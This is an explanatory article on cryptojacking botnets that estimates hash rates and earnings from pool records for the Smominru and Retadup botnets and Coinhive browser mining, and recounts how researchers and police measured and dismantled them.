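# Cryptojacking botnets as evidence on stealing computing power at scale

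## How hijacked machines mine coins, and how the take is measured

Cryptojacking is the use of other people's computers, without permission, to mine cryptocurrency. Mining is the repetitive calculation that adds transactions to the public ledger of a currency such as Bitcoin or Monero, and it earns new coins for whoever does it. A cryptojacker avoids the expense of hardware and electricity by installing a mining program on somebody else's machine or hiding one in a web page. The owner pays for the electricity and has a slower computer. The larger operations run botnets, which are sets of hijacked machines (hosts) that the thief controls through a command server.

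News about botnets usually leads with the number of hosts, which doesn't show how much work the machines did for the thief. For most kinds of malware, outsiders have no good way to measure that work, but with mining they often can. Mining pays in proportion to the computation done, and the payments often leave a public trace, so a researcher who knows how many coins a thief received can estimate the computing power used to earn them.

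### From puzzle to payout

To add a block to the ledger, a miner has to solve a puzzle called the proof of work. The miner takes the contents of the proposed block, attaches an arbitrary number, and feeds both to a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking number of fixed length. If the output is small enough, the block is valid. If it isn't, the miner changes the arbitrary number and tries again. Bitcoin uses the classic version, described in Trail of Bits' *State of the Art Proof-of-Work* (2019), in which the output must begin with a set number of zero bits. Each additional zero doubles the expected number of attempts. Nobody knows a faster method than trial and error, but anyone can check an answer by running the hash function once.

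Monero, the privacy coin that most cryptojackers mine, has a slightly different rule. The output multiplied by a number called the difficulty must be less than 2²⁵⁶ (Rüth, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2018, *Digging into Browser-based Crypto Mining*). A difficulty of one billion therefore means that a block takes about one billion attempts on average. The network resets the difficulty after every block so that a new block appears roughly every two minutes, regardless of how many miners compete. Extra computing power therefore reduces the coins earned per attempt without increasing the total.

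The hash rate is the number of attempts per second, written H/s. A whole network's hash rate can't be measured directly, but dividing the difficulty by the time between blocks gives a good estimate. In spring 2018 Rüth and colleagues found a median difficulty of 55.4 billion, which gives 462 million H/s with a block time of 120 seconds. The estimate depends slightly on the block time used. WhatToMine's *Monero (XMR)*, a page of live mining statistics, showed 5.54 billion H/s in early October 2025 because blocks were then arriving every 113 seconds; the nominal 120 would have given about 5.2 billion. EconoTimes' *Monero Hashrate Reaches 7.17 GH/s, 4.9% Below January Peak* (2026) gave an estimate of 7.17 billion H/s as of 26 October 2026.

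At the October 2025 difficulty, a single computer making 1,000 attempts a second would wait about twenty years for a block, so miners join pools. A pool gives each member the same kind of puzzle with a much easier target. An answer that meets the easy target is called a "share". It is worth nothing to the network, but it is statistical proof of the member's work. If the easy target takes 100,000 attempts on average and a member submits 600 shares a minute, that member must be making about a million attempts a second. Occasionally a share also meets the full difficulty. The pool then wins the block, and the operator divides the reward among members according to the work they proved.

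To get paid, a pool member has to identify itself, usually with a wallet address, which is where the pool sends the coins. This weakens the thief's privacy, because the mining program on a hijacked machine normally has to give the pool an address or account name, and a researcher who captures a copy of the program can often recover it.

### Why thieves moved to Monero

In Bitcoin's early years, an ordinary desktop could earn some money by mining. Then manufacturers built chips that only compute Bitcoin's hash function, and these were so much faster than general-purpose processors that a desktop's share of the network's total hash rate fell to almost zero. Mining income depends on that share, so a thief earns almost nothing from a hijacked desktop, even though someone else pays for the electricity.

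Monero launched in 2014 with a hash function, CryptoNight, that needs fast memory as well as arithmetic, which made specialised chips much less attractive to build. Monero also hides who pays whom, which appeals to criminals. Thieves increasingly chose it over Bitcoin. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil (2019), in *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem*, counted 223 Bitcoin-mining and 281 Monero-mining malware samples that first appeared in 2014. For 2017, they counted about 3,800 for Bitcoin and 31,000 for Monero. When they looked up the thieves' Bitcoin addresses at the available pools, they found less than 5,000 dollars in earnings.

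CryptoNight's protection wore thin, though. Graphics cards came to outperform ordinary processors at it, as CoinDesk (2019) reported, although its designers had meant it to favour processors. In March 2018 the Chinese manufacturer Bitmain announced a dedicated Monero machine, the Antminer X3. Monero's developers answered by altering the algorithm the next month, and the network's hash rate fell sharply, according to TweakTown's *Monero hard fork successful, miners rejoice*. They altered it again in October 2018 and March 2019. (Each change also stopped many cryptojacking campaigns, since miners on hijacked machines need updating like any others.)

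The longer-lasting answer was RandomX, which replaced CryptoNight on 30 November 2019. Each attempt under RandomX runs a set of randomly generated programs that mix whole-number arithmetic, floating-point arithmetic and branching, and use about two gigabytes of memory. It was designed so that a chip that did this well would look a lot like an ordinary processor, and it puts graphics cards at a disadvantage. According to the project's documentation, *RandomX*, the memory requirement also disqualifies many of the cheap connected devices that often fill large botnets, and makes mining inside a web page infeasible.

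Specialised hardware has since come back. WhatToMine lists Bitmain's Antminer X9 at one million attempts per second (H/s) for 2,500 watts, or 400 attempts per joule. *RandomX v2 testing*, by the RandomX developer SChernykh, reports 318 per joule for the best ordinary processor tested in early 2026, though that figure leaves out the energy used by the rest of the computer. The gap is far smaller than in Bitcoin, and a hijacked desktop still earns a little Monero in 2026.

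### What one machine can do

The RandomX documentation gives hash rates for the same five processors under both algorithms, CryptoNight being in its 2019 variant:

| Processor | CryptoNight (H/s) | RandomX (H/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Intel Core i9-9900K (fast desktop) | 660 | 5,770 |
| AMD Ryzen 7 1700 (desktop) | 520 | 4,100 |
| Intel Core i7-8550U (laptop) | 200 | 1,700 |
| Intel Core i3-3220 (older budget desktop) | 42 | 510 |
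| Raspberry Pi 3 (hobby board) | 3.5 | 20, in a slow low-memory mode |

On the four full-sized machines, the RandomX hash rate is eight to twelve times the CryptoNight hash rate. Hash rates from before and after November 2019 are therefore not comparable. A botnet running at five million H/s in 2018 was using roughly ten times as much hardware as one with the same hash rate in 2020. The same problem could arise with RandomX v2, the revised algorithm that SChernykh's tests were for, because each attempt takes about 53 percent more operations.

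Mining speed varies just as widely between machines. In SChernykh's tests a top desktop processor, the AMD Ryzen 9 9950X, reached about 27,000 H/s, while another user posted about 455 H/s for an Intel quad-core chip from 2007. Speed at full load also depends on power settings. Limited to 100 watts instead of 285, the 9950X still reached 73 percent of its top speed. Mining in a browser was slower than mining with a native program. Rüth and colleagues assumed 20 to 100 H/s per visitor under CryptoNight, and measured 20 on a 2013 MacBook Pro.

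Most hijacked machines are not at the top of this range. The security company Akamai found that the victims of a botnet called Smominru were mainly small servers with one to four processor cores, plus a couple of hundred machines with more than eight. Based on benchmarks, a reasonable estimate for a typical hijacked office computer or small server is about 40 to 200 H/s under CryptoNight and 500 to 2,000 H/s under RandomX. A virtual server with one slow core would fall below that.

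### Counting the hosts and counting the coins

Researchers have four main ways to size a campaign, and they measure different things.

Many host counts come from sinkholes. Infected machines find their command server by looking up a domain name. Defenders who gain control of that name can point it at their own server, the sinkhole, and count the hosts that connect. The count can be too high or too low. A home computer whose provider keeps changing its address can appear several times, while fifty infected machines in one office may share a single address and appear once. Hosts that rely on a different domain are missed entirely. A count that runs for weeks also overstates the botnet's size at any one time, because it includes machines that were never infected on the same day. And a host can keep contacting its command server without mining anything, perhaps because the mining program crashed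 or antivirus software deleted it.

Pool statistics measure the mining work much more directly. Monero's ledger conceals payments, so researchers can't add up a thief's receipts from the public record as they could with Bitcoin. But many pools show a wallet's record to anyone who enters its address. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil extracted about 16,000 wallet addresses and other account names from malware, then queried the main pools for their records repeatedly between July 2018 and April 2019. Each pool that publishes records showed the total paid, the current hash rate and the time of the last share; some also gave a payment history. These data are good because pool operators have a strong incentive not to pay for work that nobody did.

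The main fault of these estimates is that they tend to be too low. Researchers see only the wallets that turn up in captured malware, and only at pools that publish earnings. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil found 4,980 email accounts at one pool, minergate, that disclosed no earnings, and they also found a few private pools. Thieves also change wallets. Proofpoint's *Smominru Monero mining botnet making millions for operators* lists one address that had collected about 2,000 Monero by September 2017 and a second that collected about 6,800 over the following months. An estimate based only on the second address would have missed nearly a quarter of the total.

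Grouping wallets can cause errors in the other direction. To total a campaign's earnings, researchers have to decide which wallets belong together, and a false link counts two thieves as one. Free mining programs often spend 2 to 5 percent of their time mining for their own developers, so the same donation address appears in the malware of unrelated thieves. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil excluded 14 such addresses by hand. They also preferred to report earnings in Monero, because its price swings widely and nobody knows when the thieves sold their coins.

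Pool statistics rarely reveal the number of machines. Pool operators may ban a wallet that thousands of computers are using at once, so some thieves route all their hosts through a proxy, which makes them look like one very busy member. Akamai described an operation whose hash rate dropped from 3.3 million H/s to zero after the company's researchers got a single proxy banned. The number of "miners" in a pool's public totals is also an unreliable count of machines. WhatToMine listed 2,329 miners at c3pool with a combined 404 million H/s, an average of about 173,000 H/s each, which is six times the speed of the fastest desktop processor in SChernykh's tests.

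Researchers occasionally get into the operators' own server. Guardicore Labs, whose work Akamai now publishes, did so with Smominru in 2019, and SecurityWeek reported that the operators had logged each host's internal and external addresses, operating system, processor load and running processes. Internal addresses help to separate machines that share one external address, and hardware details allow a much better guess at hash rate. Counting infections in such logs would still overstate the number of machines, because a quarter of Smominru's victims were reinfected after removing the malware. One server may also hold records for only part of a botnet.

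Honeypots, decoy machines that defenders deliberately leave exposed, are the best source on how thieves behave, including which mining program they install, which wallet it pays and how hard it drives the processor. They are a poor measure of a campaign's size because they record attempts to break in. A campaign that attacks the same decoy every hour may have fewer real victims than one that attacks it once.

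When analysts know only the number of hijacked hosts, they sometimes multiply it by an assumed income per host. In early 2018 Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, estimated that 1,000 hijacked systems would earn about $90,000 a year and that botnets of millions could bring in more than $100 million, as SecurityWeek reported. These figures are potential earnings and assume that every host mines steadily at a good rate. They are least reliable for the largest botnets, because millions of added hosts would raise the mining difficulty and so reduce what each host earned.

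### Two formulas

Coins give a way to check such projections. Because a miner's expected share of the new coins equals its share of the network's hash rate,

**botnet hash rate = network hash rate × (coins the botnet earns per day ÷ coins the network issues per day)**

The result is an average over the period in which the coins arrived, so it accounts for hosts that were switched off or cleaned up. It is slightly low when the pool keeps a fee. Luck has little effect over weeks because the pool evens out payouts. This formula is the more reliable of the two because it doesn't require a host count.

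A host count comes in when the question is how much of the stolen hardware the thief managed to use:

**share of capacity used = botnet hash rate ÷ (number of hosts × hash rate of one host at full load)**

In a hypothetical network that runs at one billion H/s and issues 1,000 coins a day, a thief whose wallet receives 10 coins a day has 1 percent of the network's computing power, or 10 million H/s. If a sinkhole counts 50,000 hosts and a typical one could do 1,000 H/s, the botnet's theoretical capacity is 50 million H/s, and the thief is getting 20 percent of that.

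That 20 percent is sensitive to errors in its inputs. If half of the 50,000 hosts are duplicates, it becomes 40 percent. If the thief also has a second, undiscovered wallet that earns as much as the first, it becomes 80 percent. If the original counts are right but the typical host can do 2,000 H/s, it falls to 10 percent. A result above 100 percent proves that at least one input is wrong, most often the number of hosts or the speed assumed for each. A low result is harder to interpret. Computers that their owners switch off at night, mining programs that never started, and miners that thieves deliberately run below full load all lower the figure, and telling them apart requires evidence from the hosts.

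## Smominru and Retadup: botnets of Windows computers

In January 2018 Proofpoint counted more than 526,000 Windows computers in Smominru, a botnet that mined Monero. In the summer of 2019 French police removed a second mining botnet, Retadup, from about 850,000 computers with the help of the Czech antivirus company Avast, which described the operation in *Putting an end to Retadup*. Pool records show at least part of what the operators earned in both cases, so the number of infected computers can be compared with the work the thieves got out of them. The average Smominru host contributed only about 7 H/s, when a typical machine of that kind could do 40 to 200, and Retadup's hosts seem to have contributed even less.

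### What Proofpoint found in 2018

Smominru, also called MyKings or DarkCloud, has been active since at least 2016. Its miner spread through EternalBlue, which exploits a flaw in Windows file sharing and was allegedly developed by the US National Security Agency. Microsoft had published a fix before the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue in May 2017, so Smominru mostly reached machines whose owners were not installing updates.

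Proofpoint counted the infected hosts with a sinkhole, which it ran with help from abuse.ch and the Shadowserver Foundation, two organisations that track malicious networks. Proofpoint believed that most of the hosts were servers. Russia, India and Taiwan had the most infected hosts.

The earnings figures come from the records of MineXMR, the mining pool that the operators used. By the end of January 2018 they had mined about 8,900 XMR, worth $2.8 million to $3.6 million at that week's prices, and were mining about 24 XMR more a day. Proofpoint valued those 24 coins at $8,500 "this week", meaning at that week's exchange rate. The phrase is easy to misread as a weekly total, but SecurityWeek's *Crypto-Mining Botnet Ensnares 500,000 Windows Machines* correctly gives the rate as daily. A weekly rate would not fit the total, because the operators would have needed seven years to mine 8,900 XMR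 at 24 a week.

### From 24 coins a day to a hash rate

To use the first formula in the previous section, we need to know how many coins the Monero network issued per day in January 2018 and how fast the whole network was running at that time.

Smominru's 24 XMR a day were about 0.6 percent of the roughly 3,800 XMR that the whole Monero network earned daily in January 2018. That total is estimated from the block reward in May 2018, when Rüth and colleagues found that the browser-mining service Coinhive won an average of 8.8 blocks a day and earned 1,231 XMR over the month, or about 4.5 XMR per block. Monero's issue schedule was cutting the reward by about 4 percent a month, so the January reward was about 5.3 XMR. The network produces a block roughly every two minutes, or 720 a day, which brings the daily total to about 3,800 XMR.

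For the network's speed, there is a Steemit blog post by the user surajshete, *Is monero mining is still profitable in 2018?* (2018), which gives a difficulty of 66.7 billion on 8 January. Dividing by 120 seconds gives 556 million H/s. Then:

**botnet hash rate = 556 million × (24 ÷ 3,800) ≈ 3.5 million H/s**

A hobbyist's blog post is a weak source, but a separate calculation agrees with it. Writing for Talos in the same month, Biasini, Brumaghin and colleagues were tracking another thief whose miners ran at about 350,000 H/s. They used an online mining calculator to estimate that this would earn 2.24 XMR a day. At that rate, earning 24 XMR a day takes 3.75 million H/s.

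The coins mined the previous autumn provide a second check on the botnet's hash rate. The operators' main wallet address collected about 6,800 XMR between September 2017 and 13 January 2018, or 50 to 65 XMR a day, depending on when in September they started using it. That is at least twice the late-January rate. But according to the Steemit post, the difficulty stayed near 27 billion from the end of August until late December, well under half its January level. With that difficulty and the slightly higher block reward of the time, the estimated hash rate is 2.7 to 3.5 million H/s. So the botnet's daily coins fell by half or more while its computing power stayed about the same or grew a little. The difficulty had risen because other miners joined as Monero's price went from about $80 in November to $400 at the end of December.

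A fair middle estimate for January is 3.6 million H/s, which was a lot for one thief. In mid-2018, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, checked more than two thousand wallets from mining malware for *The Rise of the Cryptocurrency Miners*. The fastest was running at 2.3 million H/s.

### The yield per host

Smominru's 3.6 million H/s, spread over 526,000 hosts, works out to about 7 H/s per host. At January's high prices, the average host earned the operators about 1.6 cents a day. Biasini and colleagues had assumed that an average hijacked system would compute 125 H/s and earn 25 cents a day, which is how Talos arrived at its projection of $100 million a year for a botnet of millions. Smominru's earnings per host were about a fifteenth of the assumed 25 cents.

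The second formula turns this into a share of capacity. At 125 H/s each, 526,000 hosts could have done about 66 million H/s, and the operators got 5.5 percent of that. The answer moves a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Share of capacity used |
|---|---|
| 526,000 hosts, 200 H/s each at full load | 3.4% |
| 526,000 hosts, 125 H/s each | 5.5% |
| 526,000 hosts, 40 H/s each | 17% |
| Half the counted hosts are duplicates, 125 H/s each | 11% |
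| Half are duplicates, 40 H/s each | 34% |
| 526,000 hosts, 125 H/s each, but Proofpoint measured the 24 XMR after the operators had lost a third of their hash rate | 8% |

A range of 3 to 17 percent seems reasonable, with the most likely values in the lower half. The figure would reach a third only if the host count and the assumed speed were both large overestimates. An undiscovered wallet could also raise the figure, and if it earned as much as the known wallet, every row would double. There is no sign of one that large, although the operators used several wallets over the years.

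### Why the yield was so low

Poor hardware is part of the explanation. The victims that Guardicore Labs found in the operators' records in 2019 were mostly small servers with one to four cores. Harpaz (2019) reported in *The Massive Propagation Of The Smominru Botnet* that Windows 7 and Windows Server 2008, both about ten years old by then, accounted for 85 percent of infections.

Still, slow machines alone can't account for 7 H/s, because that is a sixth of what an old budget desktop could reach on CryptoNight and only twice the speed of a Raspberry Pi hobby board.

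Some hosts were off for part of the day. Unit 42 found that the hash rates of several malicious wallets rose and fell once every 24 hours, and suggested that victims shut down their computers in the evening or that the malware ran only at certain times. An office computer that is on for eight hours a day loses two-thirds of its potential output. But if Proofpoint was right that most Smominru hosts were servers, which normally run all night, the average loss was much smaller.

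Double counting probably also inflated the total. This can happen within days, as it did with Kimwolf, a recent botnet of Android TV boxes. *Kimwolf Exposed*, by the Chinese security company QiAnXin's XLab, reports that 2.7 million internet addresses connected over three days, but never more than 1.83 million on any one day. Most of those boxes were in homes, where addresses change often. Servers tend to keep theirs, so the error in Smominru's count is probably smaller, and the count could even be too low if some machines shared an address.

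None of these gets close to a factor of fifteen or twenty. The larger part of the gap probably comes from hosts that reached the sinkhole but were not mining at all. There are several reasons to think there were many of them:

- The Chinese research group NetLab 360 found that one part of the botnet did the mining while another scanned for new victims, as SecurityWeek reported.
- A SophosLabs report on the botnet, Szappanos, in *MyKings*, describes a version of the miner that quits on any computer with fewer than two processors. The operators seem to have added this check themselves. A single-processor server would stay in the botnet and earn nothing.
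- Mining gangs throw each other out. Smominru's software shut down rival miners, deleted their scheduled tasks, spoiled the passwords on their secret accounts and closed the network ports through which another gang might get in. Its rivals could do the same to Smominru. Since its software left several separate footholds on each machine, a host that had lost its miner could easily go on contacting the command server.

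A comparison with a different campaign supports this. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil asked pool operators how many internet addresses stood behind certain wallets, and learned that one wallet in a campaign they named USA-138 had over 13,000. The same wallet appears in Unit 42's mid-2018 list with a hash rate of 1.25 million H/s, or about 96 H/s per address. This figure is rough, because the two measurements come from different months and an address is not exactly a machine. But it is a normal speed for an ordinary computer, and it comes from machines that had actually connected to a pool.

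If Smominru's working hosts were about as fast, about 37,000 of them were mining at any one moment, or 7 percent of the number in the sinkhole. In that case, the active miners ran at close to normal speed, but most of the half million hosts weren't running one. Deliberate throttling would also produce a low average, and mining programs offer settings for it. But Proofpoint expected Smominru to push servers much closer to their full capacity, which doesn't fit a botnet holding its miners to 6 percent.

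### The ban, and how the operators got round it

Proofpoint asked MineXMR to ban the operators' wallet address, and the pool did so several days after the sinkhole operation began. The operators used that address until 13 January 2018, then immediately switched to a new one at the same pool. They also registered new domains for their command servers. The botnet's hash rate recovered to about two-thirds of its earlier level.

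Proofpoint thought the operators might have lost control of the other third. If so, the sinkhole did more lasting damage than the ban. The operators could replace a banned wallet by generating a new Monero address for free, but they then had to send that address to every host. Hosts that were calling a domain the defenders now controlled would never have received it.

Later bans had similar results. In September 2018 Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil reported the wallets of the highest-earning campaign in their data, which they called Freebuf, to the largest pools. Pools had banned two of the wallets by October. The operator moved to another pool, and payments fell considerably, but Monero changed its mining algorithm in the same month and the researchers could not separate the two effects. The USA-138 operator also lost a wallet at MineXMR, moved to a different pool, and was still receiving payments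 after the algorithm change. Some pools refused to ban anyone. MineXMR cooperated but blocked only wallets with many connections, so a thief could stay below the limit by sending all the traffic through a proxy.

By late 2019, mining pools were routinely suspending Smominru's wallets. Szappanos noted that this usually happened to all of them. One suspended account had taken in 1,077 XMR by the end of July 2019. Another, with about 200 XMR collected, had stopped working at MineXMR but was active elsewhere. The operators had by then moved on to another address at a third pool. The bans reduced their income somewhat and caused them some trouble, but they could treat both as a normal part of running the botnet.

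### Smominru in 2019 and after

The victim records that Guardicore obtained show how much effort it took to keep the botnet at a constant size. Harpaz reported 90,000 infected machines on more than 4,900 networks during August 2019, and an infection rate of 4,700 machines a day. That rate would produce about 146,000 infections over the full month. Repeat infections might account for some of the difference, or the daily rate may come from a shorter period. The largest group of victims on one network was 65 machines at an Italian healthcare provider.

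Harpaz says a quarter of victims caught the worm again because their owners had cleaned the machines without fixing the weakness that let it in. A botnet operator loses such a machine only briefly and can regain it without extra effort, because the worm keeps attacking by itself.

SophosLabs counted about 45,000 hosts towards the end of the same year, based on 43,900 public internet addresses. A separate count at the start of 2019 had found about 36,000. In a botnet of stable size, the number of hosts equals the number of new infections a day multiplied by the average number of days an infection lasts. With 45,000 hosts and Guardicore's figure of 2,900 to 4,700 new infections a day, the average infection lasted roughly 10 to 15 days. Some probably lasted far longer, because the botnet has several ways of surviving on a machine, which make it difficult to remove, according to Trend Micro's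 *Uncovering a MyKings Variant Via MDR*. The average implies that most owners, or rival gangs, removed Smominru within a few weeks, and that the operators replaced nearly all their hosts several times a year.

At the end of 2019, Smominru earned nearly 5 XMR a day, or about $300, down from $8,500. Szappanos attributed most of the drop in dollars to Monero's price. Smominru's computing power fell less than its dollar income. The Monero network was issuing only about 1,500 XMR a day by then, so Smominru's share was about 0.3 percent, half its share in January 2018, with less than a tenth as many hosts.

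That is hard to explain if all 526,000 hosts of 2018 were working, and much easier if only a few tens of thousands were. Changes in the mix of hardware on the Monero network and in how hosts were counted may also have contributed, but the simplest explanation is that the number of working hosts stayed roughly constant.

The operators later made far more money by other means. Avast found that since 2019 they had amassed at least $24 million in Bitcoin, Ethereum and Dogecoin, and The Record put the figure at over $24.7 million in 2021. Hijacked Windows machines could hardly have mined that much Bitcoin. But Szappanos had already described a tool in the botnet that stole all three currencies. When a victim copied a wallet address, the tool replaced it with the operators' own, so the payment went to them. At the end of 2019, SophosLabs could see almost no earnings from the tool and dismissed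 it as a minor sideline. If it was the main source of the $24 million, as seems likely, theft brought in roughly eighty times as much per year as mining did at the late-2019 rate, partly because cryptocurrency prices rose up to 2021.

Despite attempts to stop it, the botnet was still breaking into servers in 2021, according to The Record. Darktrace's *Botnets* ranks it among the most prevalent and sophisticated botnets of recent years.

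### How Avast and the Gendarmerie removed Retadup

Retadup was a worm that spread between Windows computers through shared and removable drives, where it left files that looked like the user's own folders. Most victims were in Spanish-speaking Latin America. The worm was active for years and usually installed a Monero miner, though it sometimes installed ransomware or a password stealer.

Avast began to follow Retadup closely in March 2019, after noticing how carefully its miner was hidden. Avast's analysts found a design flaw in how infected computers communicated with their command server. The flaw let whoever controlled the server make the worm delete itself without running any new program on the victims' computers. This mattered legally and practically, because the police would otherwise have had to run their own code on hundreds of thousands of other people's computers.

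Most of the command servers were in France, so Avast took the plan to the French National Gendarmerie at the end of March. The Gendarmerie's cybercrime unit, C3N, opened a case and obtained a copy of the server's disk from the hosting company. Avast received only the parts without personal data about victims. Everyone involved had to work in secret for the next three months, because if the operators had discovered the plan, they could have sent ransomware to every infected computer to make a final profit.

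The prosecutor gave permission in July. On 2 July the Gendarmerie replaced the criminals' server with its own, and several thousand hosts connected in the first second. The FBI took down the parts of the network in the United States, and by 8 July the operators had lost control of the whole network. Mining stopped at the same time, because the hosts got their mining work through the command server. By 19 August, according to TechSpot's *Avast and French police stop cryptomining worm, disinfect 850,000 computers*, more than 850,000 computers had connected and been disinfected. NDTV reported that the Gendarmerie called the operation a "world-first". Nobody had been arrested at that point.

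### What Retadup's server showed

Each host regularly sent its operators a short description of itself, including the version of Windows, any antivirus software, and whether the miner was running. From the server's records, Avast worked out that the average host had 2.94 processor cores, and that two or four was most common. The majority ran Windows 7. More than 85 percent had no antivirus program beyond what came with Windows. (The operators' own server had none that worked either, and all the program files on it carried a different gang's virus.)

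The pool payments were much smaller than expected from 2.5 million processor cores, the nominal total for 850,000 hosts with an average of 2.94 cores each. The operators mined at MineXMR through a proxy on the command server, and their address there earned 53.72 XMR in the nearly one month it was active. Avast valued this at about $4,200.

That is about 1.9 XMR a day. The network was issuing around 2,150 a day in spring 2019, so this wallet had a little under 0.1 percent of Monero's computing power. The network's speed changed a lot that spring, but even on a generous assumption of one billion H/s, the wallet's share was about 900,000 H/s, or about 1 H/s for each of the 850,000 hosts. At the 462 million H/s that Rüth and colleagues had found a year earlier, the rate per host would be about half that. A working machine runs at 40 to 200 H/s, so Retadup's operators were getting between 0.25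 and 3 percent of the hosts' capacity.

The true yield per host was probably higher. Avast pointed out that the operators may have been mining at other pools through other proxies during the same weeks. The server ran the proxy software on three ports, and old settings files showed that the operators had tried five pools and marketplaces besides MineXMR. If the proxies on all three ports earned the same amount, the yield would be up to 3 H/s per host. The host count is also a total for seven weeks in July and August, several months after the payments, and includes machines that were never on at the same time.

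Another possible cause is that Monero changed its algorithm on 9 March 2019, the same month as Avast's data on the botnet's mining power. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil observed that after such a change many hijacked machines keep mining with outdated software. Their processors work as hard as before and their owners pay for the electricity, but the pool rejects the results and the thief earns nothing. Retadup's operators could update infected machines from the server, so the problem need not have lasted long, but a machine that was switched off or out of contact would have kept the outdated software until it next connected.

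Some press reports gave much larger earnings. CoinGeek wrote that the botnet had made millions of dollars' worth of Monero in three years. At $4,200 a month, the only monthly figure Avast could document, three years would bring in about $150,000. The real total could well be higher, because Monero was worth several times more in early 2018 and there may have been other wallets. But even two million dollars would require a monthly average thirteen times Avast's figure.

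### The two botnets side by side

Because the mining algorithm and the difficulty changed between these cases, the fairest comparison is the share of Monero's new coins that each botnet earned:

| | Smominru, January 2018 | Smominru, late 2019 | Retadup, spring 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts counted | 526,000 | 45,000 | 850,000 |
| XMR per day | 24 | nearly 5 | 1.9 (one wallet) |
| Share of all new XMR | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.09% |
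| Share per 100,000 hosts | 0.12% | 0.7% | 0.01% |

The larger the host count, the less each host yielded, and the highest and lowest yields per host differ by a factor of about seventy. Undiscovered Retadup wallets might reduce that factor to twenty or thirty, but would not bring the yields close to equal. The three counts also measure different things. Avast's includes every machine that connected over seven weeks, even any that came online only once every two weeks, while SophosLabs' comes from a much smaller set of endpoints it had observed.

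The botnets also differed in how easily defenders could shut them down. Guardicore found more than 20 servers behind Smominru, with many of the files stored on several of them. Each infected machine had several components that could download the others again, so removing most of them was not enough. Retadup's operators had eleven versions of their control software, but kept them all on one server and ran their mining proxy there too. This let the police end the mining on every host within a week.

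## Coinhive: mining in the browsers of website visitors

Coinhive, a German company, made it possible to mine on strangers' computers without installing anything, whereas the operators of Smominru and Retadup had to break into each computer and then stop its owner and rival gangs from removing their software. From September 2017 until March 2019, Coinhive supplied a script that website owners could add to their pages to mine Monero on each visitor's processor while the page was open. In spring 2018, visitors' computers mined about 45 XMR a day, nearly twice what Smominru had been mining in January, although a typical visitor stayed for only a few minutes.

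### How a web page could mine

Browser mining predates Coinhive. *A first look at browser-based cryptojacking* (Eskandari, Leoutsarakos and colleagues, 2018) traces it to 2011, when programmers wrote scripts that mined Bitcoin in a web page. Specialised chips soon made those scripts worthless. The developers of a later project, Tidbit, shut it down in a 2015 settlement with the New Jersey Attorney General's office, which objected to websites using people's processors without clear notice and a chance to refuse.

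By 2017, ordinary processors could mine Monero at a worthwhile rate, and the main browsers had begun to support WebAssembly, a format that lets a web page run compiled code at close to the speed of an installed program. Coinhive's miner used WebAssembly to mine Monero on visitors' processors, and its imitators mostly copied it. *Thieves in the Browser*, by Musch, Wressnegger and colleagues, compared the WebAssembly code from 1,939 mining sites and found almost no variety.

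A website owner who signed up received an identifier called the site key and pasted a few lines of code containing it into a page. When somebody opened the page, the browser downloaded the miner, started it on several processor cores and connected to Coinhive's servers, which sent it puzzles to solve. The servers credited each correct answer to the site key. Coinhive kept 30 percent of the coins and paid the rest to the owner. Mining stopped when the visitor closed the page.

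Browser miners worked on very small puzzles. *Inadvertently Making Cyber Criminals Rich* (Bijmans, Booij and Doerr, 2019) includes an exchange between a browser miner and its server in which one accepted answer counts for 128 attempts. A desktop computer making 80 attempts per second (80 H/s) needs less than two seconds for that, so the site owner lost very little work when a visitor left mid-puzzle.

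### Sites that asked, sites that didn't, and hacked sites

Coinhive's original script did not ask visitors for permission, and the company left it to website owners to tell them about the mining. The Pirate Bay, a popular file-sharing site, was running the script without any notice within three days of the launch. After complaints, the administrators said they had been testing it, asked whether users would rather have advertisements, and removed the code. The script later returned with a disclaimer at the bottom of the home page.

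Attackers also put miners on websites without the owners' consent. In October 2017 they put one on PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, where it ran for at least four hours. They could reach many sites at once by tampering with software that the sites all loaded from one place. In November 2017 an altered version of LiveHelpNow, a chat tool, spread a miner to nearly 1,500 sites. The following February an altered version of Browsealoud, a reading aid, spread one to about 4,200 more, including the site of the UK's data protection regulator. Attackers also put miners in advertisements, including some that YouTube showed to viewers in Japan, France and three other countries for almost a week in January 2018.

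Few sites asked visitors for permission before mining. In October 2017 Coinhive launched AuthedMine, a version that could not start without the visitor's agreement, but Rüth and colleagues found it on far fewer sites than the original script.

Outsiders often struggle to tell whether a site's owner or an intruder installed a miner. The American broadcaster Showtime declined to explain how Coinhive's script got onto its streaming site, and an analytics company whose code surrounded the script denied putting it there. The cause was clearer when one person or group was mining on many sites. Bijmans and colleagues traced most of these campaigns to compromised third-party software, such as plug-ins for the publishing program WordPress. Few resulted from a deliberate choice by site owners.

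### Finding Coinhive's blocks

Researchers studying Coinhive had no wallet address to look up at a mining pool, because a web page contained only the site key and Coinhive ran the pool itself.

Rüth and colleagues worked from Monero's public ledger instead. Every block contains a list of transactions, and the first one pays the reward to whoever mined the block. A fingerprint of the whole list (the root of a "Merkle tree", a structure of nested hashes) is part of the puzzle the miner has to solve. Since each pool pays the reward to itself, two pools never have the same list, so they never work on the same puzzle.

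Coinhive had to send its current puzzles to any browser that requested them. For four weeks in April and May 2018, the researchers connected to all 32 of its servers and requested a new puzzle every half second, collecting up to 128 different puzzles for each block. Whenever a new block appeared on the ledger, they computed the fingerprint of its transactions and looked for it in their collection. A match proved that one of Coinhive's visitors had mined the block. The method can miss blocks, as it did when the researchers' equipment was down, but it can't attribute blocks mined by others to Coinhive.

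Coinhive mined a median of 8.5 of Monero's 720 daily blocks, or 1.18 percent, and earned 1,271 XMR over the four weeks. The whole network ran at 462 million H/s, so Coinhive's share was about 5.5 million H/s, about 1.5 times Smominru's estimated 3.6 million. Assuming 20 to 100 H/s per browser, Rüth and colleagues concluded that between 58,000 and 292,000 visitors were mining at any one time.

The number of blocks rose on several public holidays, when more people were presumably browsing. Full-month totals for May, June and July were similar, between 1,215 and 1,293 XMR. Coinhive had reported a much higher rate of 13.5 million H/s in September 2017, but that was a momentary peak.

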